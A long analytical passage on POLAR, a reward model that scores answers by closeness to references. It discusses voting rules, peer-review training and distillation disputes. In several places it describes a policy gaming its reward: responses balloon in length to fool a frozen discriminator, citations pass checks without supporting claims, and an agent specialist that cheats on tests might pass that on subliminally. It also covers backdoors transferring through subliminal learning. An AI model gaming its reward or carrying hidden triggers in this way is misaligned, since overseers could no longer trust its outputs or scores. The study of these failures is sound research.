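With all eight features and a policy that had already copied the demonstrations, freezing the discriminator wiped out all the benefit of PARED and much of the benefit of copying. The weights on length explain this result. The frozen discriminator for adults gave length a weight of 2.57 and squared length a weight of 2.75, so going from 500 to 1,500 tokens multiplies its estimated odds that a response came from GPT-5.1 by about 13, ignoring interactions between length and the other features. The demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens, but a formula fitted mostly to responses of ordinary length can give unreasonable scores to much longer ones.

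The policy exploited this: its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the AUC fell to 0.076. More than 90% of the time, the discriminator now rated the policy's responses as more typical of GPT-5.1 than GPT-5.1's own. With retraining, the average length grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC stayed near 0.54. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the responses from the run with retraining 84.2% of the time.

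Removing the length feature was another remedy, since the frozen and retrained discriminators then did about equally well. Freezing the discriminator also caused no comparable growth in length when training started from the original model, so the failure depended on the starting point as well as on the features.

POLAR might resist this kind of exploitation better than the frozen discriminators in the GAD and PARED experiments, each of which had learned to separate one set of demonstrations from one version of one policy. POLAR's training was much broader, and it can give a bloated answer a lower score for being unlike a short reference. If a policy did find a weakness, the developer couldn't look up the responsible weight or delete the feature, because POLAR takes the whole text as input. But the developer could keep training POLAR on the policy's latest answers, which would make it a retrained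 discriminator with unusually thorough pretraining. Whether that pretraining would still help is an open question, because Dou and colleagues didn't compare POLAR with a retrained discriminator, and neither the GAD nor the PARED experiments included POLAR.

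## Who decides what counts as good

Dou and colleagues object that ordinary reward models build in the subjective judgements of the people who labelled their training data. But POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt, and somebody has to supply it. A critic could argue that the judgements have only moved:

1. POLAR's score is highest when an answer matches the reference.
2. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to give high-scoring answers.
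3. The developer who runs the training picks the references.
4. So whoever picks the references decides what the policy will prefer.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because POLAR's loss doesn't guarantee that a copy of the reference gets the top score. But the argument still holds as long as the scores follow the reference, as they did in the strawberry example.

Training pushes the policy towards high scores, but the policy mostly learns what many references have in common. Changing the tone of all 1.25 million references that Dou and colleagues used would probably affect the policy, while changing a single reference would make practically no difference.

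Developers also rarely pick references one at a time. Dou and colleagues drew theirs at random from four language models, without human annotators. Reading them all at one a minute would take a person about ten years of full-time work. The developers chose the source of the references, but most of their content came from choices other people had made in training those four models.

Whoever chooses the source of the references sets the direction of training where those references agree. But the references don't determine how the reward ranks answers that differ from them, as nearly all answers a policy writes during training do.

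### A blunt reference and a gentle one

Suppose someone asks a language model to criticise a short story in which a character who dies on page two is alive on page nine. One possible reference points out the error bluntly and adds nothing else. Another begins with what works in the story, then raises the same error as something to look at. If a developer uses the same scorer to train one policy on thousands of blunt references and another on thousands of gentle ones, the first policy should end up blunter than the second, even if the people who built the scorer had no view on how to criticise a story.

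Two scorers can use the same gentle reference but weigh departures from it differently. One takes off three points for missing the fault and one point for the wrong tone, while the other does the reverse.

| Answer | Scorer strict on facts | Scorer strict on tone |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, finds the fault | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt, finds the fault | −1 | −3 |
| Gentle, misses the fault | −3 | −1 |

Both scorers give the top score to the answer that is gentle and right, so they would have much the same effect on a policy that can already write such answers. Their effects differ when the policy can't. If it starts out equally likely to give either of the last two answers, and β is 1, training with the scorer that is strict on facts makes it give the blunt, correct answer 88% of the time, while training with the scorer that is strict on tone makes it give the gentle, mistaken one just as often. When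 a policy can't write the ideal answer set by the reference, the choice of scorer therefore determines whether it gives up gentleness or accuracy.

In POLAR's case, two groups set those weights before any user chose a reference. One was the company staff who ranked answers for fine-tuning. Dou and colleagues say the staff had relevant professional expertise, but the standard the staff applied doesn't specify how to weigh a kind answer against an accurate one. The other was the researchers who assembled the pool of policies for pretraining. They chose the models for variety in training data and output, presumably without considering how much tone should count in criticism.

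What counts as good therefore depends on three sources, and a developer who downloads POLAR replaces only one of them. The developer could change the staff's contribution by fine-tuning the released Base version on new rankings, but changing the pool's contribution would require repeating the pretraining.

### Annotators and the people who instruct them

With an ordinary reward model, annotators choose between answers, and the people who write their guidelines tell them what to look for. The guidelines still leave part of the decision to the annotators. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), for every comparison an annotator has to interpret the request, work out which principles apply, and decide which one takes priority if they conflict, before picking an answer. For example, a guideline that asks for honesty and kindness doesn't determine which should take priority in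 feedback on a story with a bad ending.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) measures how much discretion this leaves annotators and concludes that it is excessive. One of the two datasets it analyzes, HH-RLHF, also supplied many of POLAR's fine-tuning prompts. POLAR's staff ranked the answers again, but they too had to settle conflicts between principles case by case. The paper also finds that reward models trained on human preferences can closely mirror how annotators use their discretion, so the annotators' unstated priorities carry over into the reward.

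It is partly possible to measure whose opinions a reward model reflects. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, turned each model's scores for the choices into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and they matched some religious groups and people with stronger political views less well.

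Some of this agreement could come from the method. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to every choice, the resulting probabilities are also nearly equal, which best matches the group whose members disagree most with each other. So the result doesn't necessarily mean that the models score Southern opinions higher. But it does show that a reward model can favour some groups without anyone deciding that it should.

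Elle also tried to steer the models towards particular groups through the prompt, and found no evidence that this overcame their biases. A reference might work better, because POLAR was trained with references, which ordinary reward models don't take as input. Elle didn't test POLAR, but its survey questions could be used to do so. A tester could supply a typical answer from each group as the reference and check whether the scores favour that group's answers.

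Another alternative is constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to compare answers and produce the labels for training a reward model. This makes the stated aims public, but someone still has to choose the principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the researchers who introduced the method described their own first list as fairly ad hoc.

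| Question | Ordinary reward model | POLAR | Written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Annotators and the authors of their guidelines | Whoever picks the references, the staff who ranked answers, and the researchers who assembled the pool | The authors of the principles, and the developers of the model that applies them |
| Can people inspect the choice prompt by prompt? | Only by scoring test answers, or reading the comparisons if they are public | Yes for the reference; only by scoring test answers for the weights | Yes for the principles; only by running the model for how they apply |
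| What does a change require? | New rankings, then retraining the scorer and the policy | New references, then retraining the policy; new rankings as well if the weights are to change | Edited principles and new labels, then retraining the scorer and the policy |
| What happens on a prompt nobody foresaw? | It gets a score, possibly a poor one | It gets no score until someone supplies a reference | The principles may conflict or not apply |

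The last row concerns training prompts. After release, the policy answers new prompts without any of these scorers and has to extrapolate from what it learned.

### What an example shows and what it hides

The best argument for references is that people can see and replace them. To find out what a policy learned to do with a beginner's short story, anyone can read the references for such prompts. If the references are too harsh, an editor can rewrite them without knowing anything about reward models. Writing a reference also settles conflicts that a guideline leaves open, because the writer has to decide how to combine honesty with kindness for that particular story. One scorer can also serve several groups with different references, whereas PARED trained a separate discriminator for each of its two audiences.

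However, leaving the scorer alone saves little computation. Fine-tuning the larger POLAR takes about 8 GPU-hours, while training an 8-billion-parameter policy with it takes about 1,500, and changing the references means repeating the longer run. The main saving is in human labour, since the developer doesn't need 150,000 new rankings. But if people have to write the new references, a few thousand good ones may take more work than a much larger number of comparisons.

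The best argument against references is that they don't include the reasons behind them. A gentle reference critique of a beginner's story could reflect a belief that all criticism should be gentle, that beginners need encouragement, or that this particular story deserved gentle treatment. These beliefs would lead to different critiques of a professional novelist's work, and the policy has to infer which one applies from other examples. A written principle can specify when it applies, and people can dispute it directly, whereas to dispute a policy learned from examples they first have to work out what the examples have in common.

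A single reference also has only one author, or is one agreed text, so it records no disagreement. A set of comparisons can record that 60% of annotators preferred one answer and 40% the other, even if training later discards much of this information. This difference matters a great deal for contested questions. Conitzer and colleagues argue that any one answer to a controversial question will leave out relevant considerations on one side.

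### References as votes

One possible remedy is to use references from many people, but the developer then needs a way to combine them. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. Its best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow required that the collective ranking place one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and that its order of any two options depend only on how people order those two. The only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. A developer who writes every reference is close to being such a dictator, at least over which answer ranks first.

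Conitzer and colleagues show how much the rule matters with an example in which 23 people rank three options, which can stand here for three answers to a prompt.

| Number of people | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
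- Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at majorities between two answers at a time. Most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it drops the narrowest of these majorities, A's over B, and B wins.

An ordinary reward model comes closest to the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and freedom to score every answer separately, training on the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the loss as a "hidden ballot box" for this reason. In the example, the rule favours C, which has the fewest first places but comes last for only four people. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism of the Borda count is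 that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

A closeness reward follows a different rule. To extend the example to references, suppose each of the 23 people writes their first choice as a reference, and the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. B then gets an average reward of 9/23, or 0.39, while A gets 0.35 and C gets 0.26. Without a penalty, the policy learns to answer B every time. This is plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins and second choices don't count.

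With a graded score, the winner depends on the scorer. Suppose C is a compromise that scores 0.7 against a reference of A or B, and that A and B score 0.7 against C but 0 against each other. C's average score is now 0.78, B's is 0.57 and A's is 0.53. The votes are the same, but C beats B because the scorer treats C as close to both A and B. So the people who shaped what POLAR scores as close also helped to choose its voting rule, probably without realising it.

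If the reward also subtracted the policy's similarity to itself, exact matching would lead the policy to give A, B and C in proportion to how many people rank each first, so everyone's favourite would appear some of the time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answers to a controversial question could be fairer than always giving the same one. They also suggest choosing a few answers that together represent what people want and listing them in a single response. A reference could also list several answers, so a single text could represent more than one side.

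Ordinary preference learning can also require a measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues describe how adding near-copies of one answer to a set of comparisons can change the scores of the others. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, and proved that this solves the problem for a given measure of closeness, but someone still has to choose that measure. References have a similar weakness. If a developer takes ten references from one writer and one from each of ten others, the first writer gets ten times as much weight as each of the others.

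Neither comparisons nor references show how strongly people feel. If half of a population prefers A and half prefers B, the comparisons look the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent or the two halves are bitterly opposed. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart. A reference shows in detail what its author would say, but not how much the author would mind a different answer.

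Some writers doubt that better voting is what alignment needs. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, notes that majorities have often supported discriminatory norms, so a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. It adds that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators the budget covered. It favors explicit principles, which people can examine and contest. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats alignment as a question of justified governance, because a model that agrees with the average rater can still impose serious burdens on minorities.

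Both objections also apply to references. A representative panel could write references that are unfair to people outside it, and a developer on a tight budget will use whatever references are cheapest. But it still matters who writes them. Whoever writes explicit principles also has to decide whose views to include. Questions with one correct answer, such as how many r's "strawberry" contains, don't require a vote. For the many requests where reasonable people want different things, it is hard to see how a developer could justify a set of references without being able to explain who wrote them and why.

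### Human peer reviews as the gold standard

Researchers have already used POLAR as the reward in peer review, where experts often judge the same work differently. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained one language model to review computer science papers and another to write the authors' replies, or rebuttals. The work came from POLAR's own laboratory that August, and two of its eight authors had also worked on POLAR. They collected about 185,000 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from three major machine learning conferences and trained on 72,000 of them. Each human review served as a reference for InternReviewer, and each human rebuttal for InternAdvocate. Su and colleagues say their method rests on the hypothesis that human reviews are the gold standard for scholarly criticism.

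The reward is

total = POLAR term + format + search + citations,

POLAR term = 2 × tanh(s / 10),

where s is the score from POLAR-7B. The tanh function keeps the POLAR term between −2 and 2, so that extreme scores don't dominate. The other terms are rules. A review earns up to 1.5 for having the required sections and between 2,000 and 10,000 characters. It earns 1 if the model made one or two rounds of searches for related papers, and up to about 2 for consistent citations of papers that those searches actually returned.

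The human reviews account for little of the increase in reward. The total reward, calculated from the reported average scores, rises from 0.05 before training to 3.97 after it. The POLAR term contributes only 0.28 of that gain, or 7%, and the developers' own rules contribute the rest. This understates POLAR's influence somewhat, because the format and search terms reached their maximum within about 100 of the 800 training steps. After that, the algorithm compared several reviews of the same paper mainly by their POLAR scores and citation checks. Still, the developers, rather than the reviewers, decided much of what counted as a good review through their rules on length, structure and searching.

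Those rules also have gaps. In the sample review that Su and colleagues print, InternReviewer praises a paper on faster reasoning for addressing a neglected bottleneck, and cites another paper in support. The cited paper passes the check because it is real and came from the model's search, but it is about whether language models can plan and doesn't support the claim.

In the human preference study, annotators saw a paper with two reviews and chose the better one for correctness, depth, clarity and rigour. The table shows how often they preferred each system's review to the human one. It also gives average scores from POLAR and a reranker for how well each system's reviews match the human ones.

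| Source of the review | POLAR score | Reranker score | Preferred to the human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 0.95 | 90% |
| InternReviewer | −0.91 | 0.90 | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B (InternReviewer before training) | −2.36 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 0.77 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −4.26 | 0.59 | 25% |

Closeness to human reviews seems to track something the annotators valued. The reranker ranks the five systems in the same order as the annotators did, and so does POLAR if InternReviewer is left out. InternReviewer is the exception because training directly raised its POLAR score. It scores well above GPT-5.2 on POLAR, but the annotators liked GPT-5.2's reviews at least as much.

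The results are much harder to reconcile with the gold-standard hypothesis. Before any training, the starting model's reviews already beat the human reviews 80% of the time. If the annotators were right, the developers were training the model towards texts that were mostly worse than its own. If they were wrong, perhaps because they favoured tidy structure over insight into the paper, the 85% isn't good evidence that InternReviewer writes good reviews. It is plausible that human reviews, though individually uneven, share useful habits such as naming specific weaknesses, and that training picks up those habits. But that is a more modest claim than calling each review a gold standard.

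The gain from 80% to 85% may also be due to chance. Su and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons, but every percentage is a multiple of five, which would fit 20 comparisons per system. In that case, the gain would be a single comparison. For rebuttals, InternAdvocate won 80% of comparisons with human authors, up from 70% before training, while GPT-5.2 won 55%.

Su and colleagues describe their reward as objective, mainly in contrast to language-model judges. When they asked such a judge to compare InternReviewer with its starting model, InternReviewer's win rate was 60%, 50% and 35% in three runs on the same inputs. POLAR avoids this problem because it always gives the same texts the same score. But that score still depends on the human reviewer's opinion of the paper and on what POLAR learned to detect from its staff and pool, both of which are contestable.

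That matters most when reviewers disagree. Conferences normally send a paper to several reviewers, and Su and colleagues don't describe any special treatment of papers with more than one review. Suppose two reviewers praise a paper's experiments and a third notices that the test data had leaked into the training data. If each review serves as a reference in turn, and the score depends mainly on the verdict on the experiments, praise earns the higher reward two times out of three. The policy would learn to agree with the majority, even though only the third reviewer understood the problem. Rewarding closeness to the nearest of the three reviews would let the policy match the third reviewer without losing reward, but matching either of the others would be rewarded just as much. A conference has a senior reviewer who reads all the reviews and weighs their reasons, but the reward includes no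 such step.

### Swapping the references

A fairly simple experiment could measure how much the choice of references affects the trained policy. Researchers would train two copies of one policy on the same prompts with the same scorer, giving one copy blunt references and the other gentle ones that make the same points, and then compare them on new prompts. Neither Dou and colleagues nor Su and colleagues report such a comparison. PARED's experiment with two audiences changed the discriminator along with the examples, so it can't isolate the effect of the examples.

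Adding a second scorer would make the experiment more informative. The researchers could fine-tune the Base version of POLAR twice on the same answers, once with rankings that put facts first and once with rankings that put tone first. Training one policy for each combination of reference set and scorer would produce four policies. At the scale of the original POLAR experiments, training all four at 8 billion parameters would take about 6,000 GPU-hours, but smaller policies and fewer prompts would probably be enough.

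The test prompts could be stories with planted faults. Readers who didn't know which policy wrote an answer would rate its tone and check whether it found the fault. If tone followed the references under both scorers, the critic would be largely right about tone. If policies trained with one scorer kept the right tone but missed the fault more often than those trained with the other, the staff who ranked the answers would have decided something that changing the references could not easily undo. The test should also include requests unlike any in training, such as someone asking whether to worry about a symptom, to find out whether learning to be gentle with writers makes a policy falsely reassure patients.

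Researchers could run a version of this experiment on real disagreement by using the peer reviews. For papers with several reviews, they could train one policy on the harshest review of each paper and another on the most favourable, keeping POLAR and all other reward terms unchanged. If the two policies then gave different verdicts on the same new papers, the difference would come from whose reviews the researchers had chosen as the standard.

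## When other AI models write the references

Human reviewers wrote the references for InternReviewer. Other language models wrote them for POLAR's own training experiments and for Intern-S1, a much larger model. Using models saves a lot of labour, but it also brings their habits and mistakes into the reward, and the companies that built the models may object.

Dou and colleagues drew their 1.25 million references at random from four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model was equally likely to be chosen, so each wrote about 312,500. Most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, as in POLAR's fine-tuning, and a smaller number came from real users of chat platforms.

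Dou and colleagues criticise methods in which a language model judges answers, because the judge's biases end up in the reward. References written by a language model can also bring that model's biases into the reward. For example, a model that tends to write at length produces long references, which can make long answers score higher, as they would with a judge biased towards length.

### POLAR in Intern-S1 and its successors

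In August 2025, a month after introducing POLAR, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Intern-S1* (2025), a technical report on an open model for scientific work. The model has 241 billion parameters and uses 28 billion of them at a time. The Intern-S1 team trained it with reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task at once, using what they call a mixture of rewards. Each answer gets a single number, which comes from a different source depending on the task.

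| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Puzzles, games and synthetic science problems | Automatic checks in the training environment |
| Mathematics, science and image questions with known answers | A verifier model and rules, giving 1 or 0 |
| Precise instructions | Checks on whether the answer follows them |
| Chat and creative writing | POLAR-7B, comparing the answer with a reference |

POLAR therefore handles the requests that verifiers and rules can't, and the team calls it the "primary reward function" for these. The prompts came from the same sources as in Dou and colleagues' experiments. To write each reference, the team used a model drawn at random from a pool of leading open and closed models. The team doesn't name the models.

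Intern-S1 reasons before it answers, and POLAR scored only the text after the reasoning. This should reduce the problem in the strawberry example, where a policy trained against a short reference could get a higher reward by skipping the counting that made it accurate. Intern-S1 can count the letters in its reasoning and then give a one-sentence answer, which scores higher against a short reference.

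The training algorithm also differs from the one in the POLAR paper. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the algorithm trains it to reproduce the better ones word by word and makes the others less likely. The references help determine which answers count as better, but the model isn't trained to copy the references themselves. The published loss has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, although Dou and colleagues' argument for POLAR began from that penalty. To keep the output varied, the loss instead limits how far about a fifth of the tokens can shift from the policy's previous version.

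It is hard to tell how much POLAR contributed to Intern-S1. The team doesn't report what share of prompts were open-ended, and its general benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and precise instruction following rather than chat or creative writing.

The laboratory hasn't disclosed whether Intern-S1's successors used POLAR. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), published in March, describes a trillion-parameter model. It gives the formula that turns rewards into training updates, but doesn't identify the source of the rewards or mention POLAR. Some of POLAR's influence may remain, because the team built the new model from Intern-S1's parameters.

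*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), published in August, doesn't mention POLAR either. It describes reinforcement learning with rewards from verifiers, and covers general conversation and safety under supervised fine-tuning. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the laboratory had stopped using POLAR for its main models. The laboratory hadn't abandoned POLAR altogether, since InternReviewer came out the same month.

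Intern-S2-Preview's training does include another kind of closeness reward. The team trained two specialist models from the same checkpoint, one for reasoning and one for agent tasks, and then combined their abilities in a single student model. The student writes an answer, and each of its tokens earns

ln(specialist's probability of the token) − ln(student's probability of the token).

If the earlier target answers A 60% of the time and a student answers A 90% of the time, the reward is ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for A and ln(0.4/0.1) = +1.39 for B, so training makes B more frequent. When the student matches the target, both rewards are zero. This reward avoids the collapse that plain closeness causes, but it requires the target's probabilities for the student's text. The team has those because it owns both models. With a closed model such as GPT-4o, outside developers have to estimate closeness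 from samples, as POLAR does.

### Four authors, one target

A policy sees only the prompt, so it can't tell which of the four models wrote the reference. Over many similar prompts, its target is the average of their distributions:

target(y) = ¼ × [p₁(y) + p₂(y) + p₃(y) + p₄(y)],

where each p is one model's probability of giving answer y. The blend can behave unlike any of the four.

This matters for refusals because HH-RLHF includes many prompts in which people tried to get harmful answers. Suppose that, for some kind of borderline request, two of the models refuse 10% of the time and the other two refuse 60% of the time. Then 35% of the references are refusals. If the reward is 1 when the policy and the reference both refuse or both answer, and 0 otherwise, answering earns 0.65 on average and refusing earns 0.35. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest reward never refuses these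 requests, which makes it less cautious than any of the four models.

If the two stricter models refused 95% of the time instead, 52.5% of the references would be refusals, and the best policy would always refuse. A change in two reference models could reverse the policy's behaviour. POLAR's scores are graded, so the policy might also learn to partly refuse, even if none of the four models does that.

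Questions about the model itself cause a similar conflict. Some references may name OpenAI as the model's maker, and others DeepSeek. Unless the developers remove such prompts, the policy can earn reward for naming the wrong company.

Blending references from several models can be an advantage when it suppresses a harmless quirk that only one of them has. Suppose one of the four models ends every answer with an offer of further help and the others never do. A policy that copied the references perfectly would make the offer 25% of the time. A policy rewarded for matching the reference on this point would make it less than 1% of the time after training, if it started at 50% and β was 0.1.

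The reward suppresses factual errors in the same way, as long as the models make different ones. But if three of the four make the same error, the reward makes that error more common. With β at 0.1, a policy that starts out right 90% of the time would end up right only 6% of the time, compared with 25% if it copied the references perfectly. POLAR might partly resist this, since its fine-tuning on human rankings may have trained it to detect some errors regardless of the reference.

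Shared errors are plausible. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that even unrelated language models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. This suggests that four reference models offer less variety than four independent authors would. The study examined what existing models write, so its result doesn't depend on how a new policy learns from them.

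Instead of choosing at random, developers could take all references on sensitive topics from one model, which would make the refusals more consistent. They could also collect answers from all four models and have a person check the prompts where the models disagree, though this would take four times as many answers and wouldn't catch mistakes that all four share.

### What a policy picks up from its references

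A model trained on another model's answers can learn that model's style without its ability or accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models to copy ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT, but on tasks that the copied answers covered poorly, the models closed little or none of the gap. Dou and colleagues' copying experiment showed a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B.

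This problem should only partly carry over to a closeness reward. In the strawberry example, POLAR scores wrong answers much lower, so if a policy sometimes answers correctly, the reward strongly favors doing so more often. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy already writes at least occasionally, so a policy that never answers correctly can improve only the form of its answers. Among the wrong strawberry answers, the one that copies the reference's short sentence scores 1.4 points higher than the one that miscounts the letters at length.

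Sun and colleagues found that copying also makes models harder to tell apart. No one has tested whether a closeness reward has this effect, but POLAR probably does, because it was pretrained to recognize authorship.

A model may also pick up traits never mentioned in its training text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model to copy the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

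Later studies have reached different conclusions about when this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex a change it can make. The table shows how often a Qwen student mentioned wolves when its teacher had a preference for them. Before training, the student mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

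| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Qwen | Names Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Names Qwen | Empty | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| Names ChatGPT | Names ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| Names ChatGPT | Names Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Changing the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the conversation) between training and testing removed most of the effect, and training all the student's parameters removed it entirely. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

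Two papers from October 2026 suggest that subliminal learning is less limited than it seemed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that students could also pick up learned skills and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The teacher and student came from the same base model, as in most such work. The paper also notes that, in an earlier study, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits could pass between models with different starting parameters, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. So the models don't have to share a base model, although the effect is most consistent when they do, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

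In the standard experiments, students copy the teacher's text token by token. A closeness reward transmits much less information, because the policy gets only one number per answer. A hidden trait could pass to the policy only if the policy's answers varied in a way related to the trait and the reward model detected that variation. POLAR is more likely to detect it than a verifier is, because its pretraining rewarded detecting small differences between authors.

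A method called Logit-Linear Selection makes this slightly more plausible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes how researchers select existing preference data by how well it agrees with a biased teacher, which writes none of the data itself. A reward similarly selects among texts that the teacher didn't write.

Even so, subliminal transfer was probably not a major factor in Dou and colleagues' experiments. Their references came from OpenAI and DeepSeek models, while the policies were InternLM, Llama and Qwen models, so they lacked the shared base model that makes the effect most consistent. The last stage of Intern-S2-Preview's training is closer to the experiments on subliminal learning, because the student and both specialists come from the same checkpoint and the student first copies some of the specialists' outputs. If the agent specialist had learned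 to cheat on its tests, the student might pick up that tendency even from examples that contain no cheating.

### What the models' developers allow

AI companies may also restrict how others use their models' output. When Dou and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI, whose models wrote about half of POLAR's references, had terms of use that barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. DeepSeek had released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to train models on its output.

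In their appendix on licences, Dou and colleagues cover benchmarks, datasets and other reward models. They state that all the models they used are available for academic research, but they don't discuss terms for training on model output. A closeness reward doesn't train the policy to reproduce that output, but this may matter little if the terms cover any use of output to develop a model.

In 2026, this kind of training became a diplomatic dispute between the United States and China. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its model Claude. It claimed they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation'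 claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said distillation was common across the industry.

The US government joined the dispute in July, when the official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations. Desai and colleagues found that Kimi K3's texts resemble Claude's, but this doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled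 Claude, because a model could also pick up Claude's style from text on the public web.

In a September 8 advisory, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how much China's AI industry relies on distillation. The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of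 distilling models*).

Anthropic's February accusation involves secret use on a much larger scale than POLAR's references. Dou and colleagues openly name the models they used, and about 625,000 of their references came from OpenAI. Anyone planning to train with POLAR still has to consider whether the reference models' terms allow it and whether the companies might later withdraw access. Using references from open models or human writers can avoid much of this problem. The Intern-S2-Preview team generated its step-by-step reasoning examples with Intern-S1-Pro and other open models, though it doesn't say that permission was the reason.

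### Borrowing references from other prompts

Developers would depend less on other companies' models if they needed fewer references. Dou and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a reference can come from a different prompt with similar reasoning, which suggests that prompts could share references. If one reference could serve 100 prompts, 1.25 million prompts would need only 12,500 references. At half an hour each, writing them would take one person about three years of full-time work, compared with more than 300 years if every prompt needed its own. A small team could finish in a few months, and its members could agree beforehand on when to refuse and what tone to use.

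However, a borrowed reference would provide less information. Suppose the prompt asks how many r's are in "strawberry", and the reference correctly states that there are 2 n's in "banana". The reference shows how to phrase the answer, but not which number is right. An answer of 2 r's matches its wording more closely than the correct answer of 3. POLAR would have to detect that the number should change, so it would rely more on its own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

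POLAR's input has room for a second prompt, so a developer could put the banana question before the reference and the strawberry question before the candidate. But the two prompts were always the same in training, so POLAR never learned to compare answers to different questions.

Dou and colleagues give no figures for their trials. A useful test would score the same right and wrong answers with references from the same prompt, a similar prompt and an unrelated one. If unrelated references worked as well as similar ones, POLAR would be scoring answers largely without using the reference, much like an ordinary reward model. If similar references worked clearly better than unrelated ones, borrowing them would save the work of writing a new reference for each prompt.

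Each borrowed reference would also affect many more prompts, so a mistake or needless refusal in one could do more damage. But these errors would be much easier to find, because a person reading one reference a minute could get through 12,500 in about five weeks, while all 1.25 million would take ten years.
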